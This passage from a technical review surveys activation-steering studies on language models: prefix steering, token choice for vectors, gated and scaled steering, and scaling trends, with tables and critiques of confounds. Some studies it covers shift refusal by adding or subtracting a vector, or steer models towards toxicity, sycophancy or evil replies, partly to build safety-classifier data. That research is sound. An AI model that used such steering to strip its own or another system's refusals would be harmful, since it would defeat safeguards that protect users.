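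These tests support the theorem's account of attention, but they don't show that ordinary steering works this way. Mean-difference vectors for safe behaviour pointed only partly in the same direction as vectors constructed to match a safety prompt. The theorem is best read as a reason to try steering briefly at the start of a reply, and separate tests are needed to show whether that works.

### Steering only the start of a reply

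Zhu and Zhu's method, prefix steering, adds the vector to a fixed number of tokens starting with the last prompt token, and sometimes to that token alone. They compared it with steering every token from the last prompt token to the end of the reply, using mean-difference vectors in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

The five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, write positively, write politely, and give the final answer to a maths problem in either of two formats. To measure how much steering reduced accuracy, Zhu and Zhu tested the steered models on knowledge questions for the first three tasks and checked the maths answers for the other two. They tried both adding the vector and rotating the stream towards it without changing the stream's length.

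Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the intended effect while reducing accuracy less than steering the whole reply. Steering five tokens had a stronger effect than steering one but generally preserved less accuracy. In some cases, steering the whole reply had the strongest effect. Prompting worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed maths answers, while steering worked better for refusal and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting for plain text is less effective because the models tend to put maths answers in a box.

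The way they chose strengths may have favoured short prefixes. They tested additive steering at relative strengths of only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and required the chosen setting to keep at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. The best strength for steering a whole reply could easily lie between two of these values. Such widely spaced values could also hurt the results for short prefixes, but probably less, if short prefixes work over a wider range of strengths.

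The maths formats give the clearest evidence that a brief injection can have a lasting effect. The model reasoned through the problem before writing its final answer, and the early injection still affected the format of that answer. The steered token's keys and values could have carried the effect, or the steering could have changed the early text in a way that led to the chosen format. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

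Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered every reply in 30-turn conversations. In one version, they also kept the keys and values computed while steering earlier replies, so that later turns could attend to steered activations as well as to the earlier text. The steered role faded at a rate they couldn't distinguish from ordinary steering. However, each version had only 18 conversations per model, and steering every reply could have hidden a small benefit from the kept keys and values.

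### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors specifically to be added to a few prompt tokens, because an ordinary vector may not suit such a brief intervention. They trained the direction and coefficient together on example replies that mentioned a target concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so they didn't have to search for a coefficient afterwards.

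They first compared placements on ten concepts for each model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The table gives the best overall score, with the best concept score in brackets. These two scores can come from different training settings.

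| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and reply tokens | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

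Steering the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but produced poor replies. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score in every model, and steering the last four tokens worked better than steering the first four. These prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a substantial part of each.

On a larger set of 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, steering these four tokens again scored higher overall than steering every token. With the better of two training objectives, the advantage was small in the Gemma models (0.80 versus 0.77 in the 2B model and 0.91 versus 0.89 in the 9B model) and larger in Qwen (1.10 versus 0.98).

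The effect on maths accuracy was much larger. Bao and colleagues had the steered models solve school maths problems, with five worked examples in a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the results for vectors trained to predict the example replies, with concept scores in brackets.

| Model | No steering | All tokens | All tokens, half strength | Four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
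| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 10.7% (1.18) | 33.6% | 50.5% (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 8.6% (0.96) | 75.2% | 68.4% (0.51) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 6.6% (1.02) | 82.0% | 78.2% (1.02) |

In the Gemma models, prompt-only steering preserved more accuracy partly because it steered the output much less. Its low concept scores fit with how attention works, since the four altered tokens were only a small part of a context with about 1,000 others. Qwen gives a fairer comparison because the concept came through equally well with both placements. There, steering four prompt tokens kept 78% accuracy, while steering every token kept only 7%.

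Halving the strength of the vector at every token recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the 9B model and Qwen, accuracy was even higher than with prompt-only steering. With the other training objective, prompt-only steering still gave higher accuracy in all three models. We can't tell from these results which placement is better, because there are no concept scores for the halved vectors on the same problems. In a separate test, where users asked the model to avoid the concept, prompt-only steering balanced concept expression and accuracy better than steering at every token, even when Bao and colleagues weakened the every-token vectors.

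Some of the accuracy loss came from missing answers rather than faulty reasoning. When a vector promoted programming concepts, the steered model sometimes wrote a correct program without stating the numerical answer. Bao and colleagues marked these responses as wrong.

They also argue that vectors designed to be added to every token can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ. But Zhu and Zhu got good results by adding ordinary mean-difference vectors at one token. They read these vectors from the last prompt token and added them there, and they targeted broad behaviours such as refusal instead of specific concepts. Either difference could explain why they didn't need special training.

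### Which token to read the vector from

CAA reads the vector at the answer letter, so it has to balance A and B across questions to keep the difference between the letters out of the vector. Reading from a chat-template token that is identical in both texts avoids this problem, because any difference in that token's activations must come from earlier tokens, through attention.

Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how much the choice of template token affects steering. They used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, people who love a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods. For each concept, they took 400 general statements and added an instruction before half of them, for instance to respond as someone afraid of marriage. They trained a model to detect the instruction from the activations and used the direction that most affected its predictions as the steering vector.

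Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table shows the share of concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues steered successfully in Llama 3.1 8B with vectors read from each token.

| Token the vector comes from | Fears | Lovers of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
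|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Attention-guided choice | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

No single token was best for every class. The opening marker worked well for fears but not for experts, while the closing marker worked for nearly every mood but hardly any fears. Someone who tested only the closing marker could easily conclude that Llama can't be steered towards fears. The same general pattern appeared with four other ways of computing the vector, including mean differences.

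The last row shows a method that chooses the token automatically at each layer. For each of the four tokens, it adds up the attention that the token pays to the instruction and takes the highest total across all prompts. It then reads the vector from the token with the highest result:

chosen token = argmax over t of [max over prompts of Σ A(t, j)]

A(t, j) is the attention from token t to token j, and the sum covers the instruction's tokens. The choice can change between layers, so a 32-layer model has 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test by steering.

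The attention-guided choice matched or nearly matched the best single token in four classes and beat it by about 24 points for experts. Picking the best single token for each class would average 73.5%, compared with 78.2% for the attention-guided method. The method is therefore useful mainly because it finds a good token without testing them all. Attention is only a rough guide, since a token can attend strongly to an instruction without receiving much useful information from it. Still, it worked better than choosing the token whose activations differed most between prompts with and without the instruction.

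Another option is to average the activations over the reply, where the model is already expressing the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues found that this gave better steering than reading from the last prompt token, which was better only for predicting which layers to steer. They also argue that vectors from prewritten multiple-choice answers transfer less well to free writing. This could help explain why the CAA refusal vector changed A/B answers without affecting open replies. However, neither they nor Davarmanesh and colleagues compared reading from the answer letter with reading from other positions on the same behaviours.

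Averaging over the reply can give a consistent vector that still steers poorly. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each occupational vector 30 times from replies by Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Even with random sampling, vectors for the same role had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher in both models. Adding them to generated tokens raised the share of replies that fully expressed the role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by only 7.0 points in Llama.

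A vector for answering in French also failed in Llama, so the problem there was not specific to occupational roles. The vector changed the language but made the text incoherent at every strength, whereas in Qwen it produced clean French in 77% of replies. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards most of their concepts by adding vectors to prompt tokens as well, so leaving the prompt unsteered may be part of the cause. But they also used different concepts, vectors and layers, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't test adding vectors to the prompt.

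## Steering only some of the tokens

Adding a vector at every token limits how large the coefficient can be, and it changes tokens that already fit the behaviour or are unrelated to it. Steering only some tokens might give the same effect with less damage, or allow a larger coefficient at those tokens.

### Gates and total strength

A gate is a number, m_t, that sets how much of the vector token t receives:

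h'_t = h_t + m_t · α · v

With a fixed gate, m_t depends only on the token's position. In Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering, for example, m_t is 1 for the first one or five tokens and 0 afterwards. A random gate sets m_t by chance, and an input-dependent gate calculates it from the text or the activations. Some input-dependent gates take any value between 0 and 1, so they scale the vector instead of switching it on or off.

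If v has length 1, the total strength over a reply is

total = α · Σ m_t

Steering all 100 tokens of a reply with a coefficient of 10 gives a total of 1,000, as does steering 50 tokens with a coefficient of 20. If the gate opens at 50 tokens and the coefficient stays at 10, the total is only 500, and the reply may read better just because it was steered less. To test whether the choice of tokens matters, an experiment should keep both the coefficient and the number of steered tokens the same.

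Matching only the total isn't enough, because a coefficient of 20 moves each steered token's activation twice as far, which may take it past the point where more steering produces less of the behaviour.

### Random tokens and opening blocks

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, compared random gates with steering a block of tokens at the start. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with vectors made from sparse autoencoder features, aiming to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic and to turn neutral openings towards fear or sadness. Classifiers scored the continuations, which were up to 128 tokens long.

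In random steering, each token received the vector with probability p. In block steering, the program made one random choice per text, steering the first 32 or 64 tokens with probability p and no tokens otherwise. The paper describes the block as part of the prompt, but its figures count generated tokens.

Eshraghi and colleagues chose the coefficient for full steering, which adds the vector at every token, and kept it fixed as they steered a smaller fraction of tokens, so total strength fell too. In Llama, randomly steering half the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from full steering. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily as more tokens were steered towards lower toxicity. Full steering evidently used more strength than reducing toxicity needed, so a smaller coefficient at every token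 might have brought an improvement similar to that from steering fewer tokens.

To protect fluency, the program used in all of these runs restored each steered activation to its original length, limited its component along the vector and penalised repeated words. In one test on Gemma, these corrections cut perplexity from about 82 to 30, so steering without them would probably harm fluency more at any p.

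At the same p, random steering usually had a larger effect than block steering. For fear in Llama at p = 0.5, random steering had about twice the effect of steering a 32-token block. But this comparison isn't fair, because the block covers only part of the text, so block steering applies less total strength. Eshraghi and colleagues also measured the fraction of tokens they actually steered in Gemma. They used the same coefficient throughout, so rows with similar fractions have similar total strength.

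| Tokens steered | p | Average fraction steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 | 0.9 | 0.274 | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 | 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering about half the tokens reduced toxicity equally well whether the tokens were chosen at random or formed a block. Block steering had a somewhat larger effect on fear, but the difference was no larger than the standard deviations, which were just under 0.03. Random steering therefore has no general advantage over block steering at equal total strength.

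The block results also average over unsteered texts, so dividing them by p gives a rough effect per steered text. At p = 0.9, this effect is about 0.26 for toxicity with either block length, while for fear it is 0.08 with 32 tokens and 0.15 with 64. Steering the second 32 tokens added almost nothing to the toxicity reduction but nearly doubled the gain in fear. Total strength alone can't explain both results. The opening words may largely determine whether a continuation is toxic, while fear may build up over several sentences.

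The best coefficient for fear tended to rise as p fell, so tests that keep the coefficient fixed may underestimate what sparse steering can do.

### Choosing tokens by their activations

A random gate can steer tokens that already show the desired behaviour and miss those that don't. Mostly the same researchers tried to avoid this in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), using the same two models and three goals. Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation points towards the desired behaviour and steers the token if this alignment is below a threshold.

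Their main gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. Let ŝ_t be the alignment of token t, measured in standard deviations above its typical value. The gate calculates

e_t = 0.75 − ŝ_t

ē_t = 0.8 ē_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t

p_t = p₀ + e_t + 0.2 ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1

Here e_t is the current token's shortfall from the target alignment, ē_t is a running average that mostly reflects the last five tokens, and p_t is the probability of steering token t. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current shortfall is 0.25. If the running average is 0.5, the probability is 0.45. If recent tokens have exceeded the target and the average is −0.5, the probability is 0.25. The experimenters adjust p₀ until the overall share of tokens steered matches the intended rate.

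Every gate used the same vector and coefficient, and on the behaviour tests the fraction of tokens steered stayed within 0.04 of the target rate. Comparisons between gates at the same rate therefore hold the nominal total strength nearly constant. With half the tokens steered in the Gemma toxicity test, a random gate reduced toxicity by 0.12, while CLABS reduced it by 0.24. CLABS without the running average reduced it by 0.21, so most of the advantage over the random gate came from using the current token.

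This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, but the methods may not have changed the activations by equal amounts. After steering, the program limited each token's component along the toxicity vector to between 0 and 40. In Gemma, steering subtracted 35 before this limit applied, so, ignoring the correction for length, a component of 30 would fall by 30 but a component of 5 would fall by only 5. CFP and CLABS favour tokens with large toxic components, so they may have changed the activations more than the random gate did, even with the same coefficient and number of tokens.

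Eshraghi and colleagues also checked whether the steered models still gave helpful answers, using 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered reply with an unsteered one. The table gives GPT-5 mini's win rates, where a value above 50% means it preferred the steered model's replies more often. Repetition is the share of three-token sequences that recur. Without steering, perplexity was 23.0 for Gemma and 21.4 for Llama, and repetition was 0.01 for both.

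| Goal and model | Measure | Prompting | Full steering | CLABS, rate 0.2 | CLABS, rate 0.5 | CLABS, rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Win rate | 42.4% | 43.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| | Perplexity | 23.5 | 41.2 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| | Repetition | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fear, Gemma 2 2B | Win rate | 50.3% | 38.4% | 48.7% | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| | Perplexity | 24.1 | 48.6 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
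| | Repetition | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Less toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate | 44.3% | 43.1% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 52.1% |
| | Perplexity | 21.9 | 36.9 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| | Repetition | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sadness, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate | 50.1% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 47.1% | 43.8% |
| | Perplexity | 22.0 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| | Repetition | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

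CLABS did far less damage than full steering in all four tests, but this comparison doesn't hold total steering strength constant. With the same coefficient, steering every token adds twice as much in total as steering half of them. Prompting adds no vector, so it has no total strength to match.

For fear and sadness, helpfulness fell as CLABS steered more tokens. Its win rates were close to those of prompting at a rate of 0.2 and lower at higher rates. CFP had higher win rates than CLABS for fear at all three rates with both judges, although CLABS had lower perplexity and repetition.

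The random gate did worse, with a win rate of 50.1%, a perplexity of 30.2 and repetition of 0.04 in the Gemma toxicity test at a rate of 0.5. Eshraghi and colleagues report the actual gate rates only for the behaviour tests, not for AlpacaEval. A gate adjusted on toxic prompts may open less often on ordinary instructions, so part of CLABS's advantage here could come from steering less often.

### Scaling strength by context

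Instead of steering a token fully or not at all, a gate can vary the strength. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, a classifier at each steered layer estimates how much a token's activation resembles those from toxic text. With additive steering, the update becomes

h'_t = h_t + σ(θ · h_t + b) · λ · v

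Here λ is the overall coefficient, θ and b are the classifier's learned weights, and σ converts its score to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, averaging the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for individual tokens.

They steered attention outputs in three models and chose the coefficient that minimised toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. With CAA, variable strength reduced toxicity more than constant strength in every model. The toxicity score fell from 25.5% without steering to 13.7% with constant strength and 8.6% with variable strength in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 18.5% to 4.5% and 3.5% in Gemma 2 2B, and from 29.4% to 14.2% and 9.8% in Qwen2.5 7B.

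These comparisons set a limit on damage but don't hold total steering strength constant. They measure toxicity on prompts likely to produce it, and perplexity and accuracy on neutral text. The gate can therefore score better just by steering neutral text less, even if which tokens it steers within a toxic reply makes no difference.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this with an example that uses bananas in place of toxic content. They first gave the model the opening of an unrelated story about an old man in a forest. Ordinary CAA turned the story into a discussion of computer code, while gated CAA continued it normally, even with twice the overall coefficient. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, where the gated version did steer, it avoided the word but drifted into nonsense about a text file.

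*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) learns to set the coefficient from a small set of prompts and example replies. *Steer Like the LLM* instead trains a strength that varies by token to imitate prompting. A prompt that made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. *Steer Like the LLM* therefore multiplies the vector by max(0, w · h_t + b), where w and b are learned from replies in which prompting succeeded.

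The experiment also included constant vectors trained with the same objective, to separate the benefit of varying the strength from the benefit of a better vector. The table shows the average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination when both methods had a coherence score of 80.

| Model | Constant, one layer | Variable, one layer | Constant, all layers | Variable, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
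| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength improved results by about 10 to 12 points when the method steered a single layer, but made almost no difference when it steered every layer. The paper suggests that the model can redistribute a constant vector's effect in later layers. Matching coherence shows which method gives a better result for the same loss of quality, but the methods' total steering strength could still have differed.

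Steering strength can also vary widely between tokens when the average is matched. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares constant coefficients with methods that adjust each token until it reaches a chosen concept score. At the same average score, constant coefficients left some tokens well above the target and others well below it.

Steering strength can also depend on time alone. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared prefix steering against linear fading, exponential fading and two adaptive methods. Some produced stronger behaviour, but none consistently did better than steering a short prefix on both behaviour and accuracy. This comparison didn't match total steering strength either.

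### Critical tokens in image descriptions

When a model describes an image, only some of the tokens depend much on the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, kept a description fixed and compared each token's log-probability with and without the image. The difference was near zero for most tokens.

They then tested whether steering should concentrate on the critical tokens. They used human image annotations from the AMBER test to identify words for real and hallucinated objects. They compared steering with a constant coefficient to targeted steering, which used a larger coefficient at these words and a smaller one elsewhere. Constant steering changed the probabilities of many background words, while targeted steering mostly changed those of the object words.

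The design nearly guarantees this result, because targeted steering adds less to the background words. The test didn't match total steering strength across conditions, and it scored a description that was already written, so it can't show whether targeted steering would produce a better one.

The full method gives better evidence because the model writes new descriptions. At every token, the method compares the model's predictions with and without the image and steers more strongly where they differ. This roughly doubles the running time. The table compares the full method with constant steering that uses the same trained vectors. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention.

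| Model | Steering | Descriptions with hallucinations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| | Constant | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| | Variable | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| | Constant | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| | Variable | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Zhang and colleagues didn't match total steering strength in this comparison, so the recovery in coverage could come from weaker steering. Weaker steering is less likely to explain the further drop in hallucinations, unless the constant coefficient was already too high. Comparing against a constant coefficient with the same total strength would test this.

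## Whether the effect shrinks as models grow

Results are mixed on whether larger models are harder to steer. CAA had less effect on refusal in larger Llama 2 chat models, and steering gave worse results in OLMo 2 32B than in OLMo 2 7B. But in experiments with hundreds of concepts, larger models were easier to steer, and a comparison of five Qwen3 models showed no clear trend. In most of these experiments, the models differed in more than size, or the same coefficient meant a different relative strength in each model.

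### Refusal in three Llama 2 models

Steering refusal has less effect as Llama 2 Chat grows from 7 to 70 billion parameters, according to *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* by Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025). They used A/B questions in which one option refuses a request, such as one for help stealing money, and the other complies. At each layer, they made a steering vector, added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every token, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

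The effect peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4, which agrees with most of the A/B sweeps in smaller models and extends the pattern to a 70B model. The best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep features in more distinct layers, but a gap of one or two layers for a single behaviour is weak evidence for that.

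They summarised the peak effects with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions, and y is the largest change that steering produced. The table lists the curve's values and roughly how many layers come after the best layer.

| Model | Value of the curve | Layers after a depth of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.21 | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.09 | 24 |
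| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.08 | 48 |

Three models can't establish a scaling law. The exponential curve has three adjustable constants, so it can pass through almost any three falling points. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the relationship is exponential, and there is no fourth model to test it on. The curve also soon gives impossible values outside the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives a change in probability of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

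More than 90% of the drop occurs between the 7B and 13B models, so the evidence that the effect shrinks comes mostly from comparing two models on one behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe the original CAA results in the 13B model as mixed, which suggests the drop may not occur for every behaviour.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the injection, but they didn't test this. The number of layers after the injection explains the results poorly. From 7B to 13B, the effect falls by more than half while the number of later layers rises only from 19 to 24. From 13B to 70B, the number of later layers doubles but the effect hardly changes. The idea could still be right, because larger models also do more computation within each layer.

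The same result could occur if the vectors were relatively weaker in larger models. Ali and colleagues set each vector's length from the average difference between paired answers, and left testing longer vectors in larger models to future work. They also measured probabilities rather than logit differences, and probabilities can hide an effect if a model already refuses nearly every time.

### Two larger experiments with opposite results

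In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used steering to generate examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers. They steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a source text. For each behaviour, they made vectors in four ways, including CAA, and tried ten coefficients. They added a vector to the newest token's activations at every layer and generated up to 256 tokens.

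The 7B model did significantly better than the 32B model in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and significantly worse in 2, on a measure that combined scores for the behaviour, coherence and variety of wording. The other 6 showed no clear difference. The average score for the behaviour alone was also lower in the 32B model, so a loss of coherence or variety doesn't fully explain its worse results.

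This study is much broader than the refusal experiment, but it has a similar weakness. Deshpande and colleagues used the same coefficients in both models without scaling them to the residual stream. The larger model also has more layers, so steering every layer adds more vectors to it. They limit their conclusion to OLMo 2 because they tested only two models from one family.

Even models of similar size can need different coefficients. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested steering towards 150 concepts in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. As the coefficient rose, steering succeeded more often at first and then less often. The range of coefficients that worked differed between models, concepts and methods. A set of coefficients that suits a 7B model may therefore miss the best range for a 32B model.

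Researchers found the opposite when they steered open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts. In their tests, "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), which announced the work's publication in *Science*. But a newer model usually has different training data and a different training recipe, so comparing it with an older, smaller one doesn't isolate the effect of size.

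In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) get a steering vector at every layer from a classifier trained to detect the concept. They add these vectors to every token, with a coefficient that varies by concept and by model. Adjusting the coefficient for each model makes the comparison fairer than using one list of coefficients for all of them.

Deshpande and colleagues also used the same kind of classifier as one of their four methods and steered every layer, so neither choice alone explains the disagreement. The two projects differed in their models, behaviours and coefficients, and in whether they steered all tokens or only the newest one.

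Differences in vector quality could also look like an effect of model size. If a fixed extraction position suits a large model better than a small one, the large model will seem easier to steer.

### What the Pythia models add

The Pythia base models are unusually suitable for studying the effect of size because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. Billa tested five of them on 23 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. Billa steered with the difference between the average activations for the two answers and measured the increase in the target answer's probability.

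| Pythia model | Average readability | Concepts counted as steerable | Average steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The third column is based on readability rather than successful steering, so the higher values for larger models don't show that they are easier to steer. Billa counts a concept as steerable if its readability, measured with the logit lens, exceeds 0.1 at some layer. In Gemma 2 2B, readability reached 0.27 for the prompts about even and odd numbers, yet steering never raised the target's probability by more than 0.006.

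In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found much higher readability scores on prompts that the model answered correctly. Larger Pythia models may therefore pass the threshold more often partly because they answer more prompts correctly.

The last column shows the average effect of steering, which changes less regularly with model size. The effect is 3.4 times as large in the 6.9B model as in the 160M model, but all of this increase comes between 160M and 410M. The effect then falls and recovers, ending almost exactly where it was at 410M. After 2.8B, the count of readable concepts levels off, while the average effect still rises slightly.

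These results show no sign that steering weakens between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but they are weak evidence that it keeps getting stronger. Billa didn't search for the best relative injection strength in each model, so even within this well-matched family, some of the variation in the effect may come from the size of the injection.

### How a fixed setting can create a trend

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary experimental choices can make steerability seem to depend on model size. They first steered five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6B to 14B, using the same coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the first token of the target word. The effect rose with every increase in model size, which made steerability look like an ability that emerges in larger models.

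At a coefficient of 1, the steering vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual stream's length across models, with no consistent relationship to model size. Two models that respond identically to the same relative strength could therefore appear to differ about twofold when compared at the same coefficient.

Matching the relative strength alone didn't make the comparison stable, so Wu and colleagues also changed the score to their usual contrast between the target concept and a matched one. They counted a concept as passing only if its vector favoured it over the matched concept, the matched concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors didn't have the same effect. They steered every model at two-thirds of its depth with a relative strength of 1.

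With that fixed setting, the share of concepts that passed varied unevenly with model size and was lowest in the 4B and 14B models, so steerability seemed to collapse rather than rise. The early test used only eight concepts, so each concept accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the share. The fixed depth was also too shallow for every model, and the best strength varied between models.

In their main search, they chose the depth and relative strength separately for each model and got steadier results. They chose these settings four times, each time using three-quarters of the 24 concepts and testing on the remaining quarter.

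| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share passing, fixed setting | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share passing, searched setting | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect, searched setting | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The average effect, measured in log-probability, rose by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B parameters, that would add 1.4 to an effect that averages about 12. The upper end of the interval would add only 3.3.

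Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend, which is a weaker claim than saying that size has no effect. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also warn that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so the models may differ in data and training recipe as well as size.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow for conclusions about model size in general. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling concepts while keeping the same five models, so it doesn't account for how the slope might change with other models. The average effect falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between 1.7B and 4B, far more than any slope in the interval could explain. An ordinary regression on the five averages gives nearly the same slope with a standard error of about 1.3, so a substantial rise or fall remains possible.

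It is also unclear which correction removed the original trend. Wu and colleagues argue that correcting the units, the score or the setting is enough on its own. To separate the causes, they compared raw and scaled vectors, each with both a fixed and a searched setting, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. But all four used the corrected score, so the comparison suggests that changing the score is enough. It doesn't show that scaling the vectors would have removed the trend under the first-token score.

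The estimated slope was 0.22 with raw vectors and a fixed setting, and 0.31 with both corrected, so the corrections didn't lower it. The experiment still shows that a steady rise can depend on how researchers measure the effect, but it doesn't show that relative strength is the main cause of this one.

### Whether steering still works above 14 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues extended the search to five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Steering still had a clear effect in all five, with every 95% confidence interval above zero. The table shows the average effects by family, using the same score as before.

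| Family | Up to 4B | 8B to 14B | 24B or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B) | 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B), 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B) | 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B) | 17.8 (14B) | |
| Mistral | | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
| Gemma 2 | | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |

Steering has a smaller effect in four of the five largest models than in nearly all the others, which could mean the effect weakens at large sizes. Wu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because these models come from more than one family and they searched fewer settings in them. They tried only two depths and three relative strengths, compared with three depths and five strengths in the main Qwen3 search.

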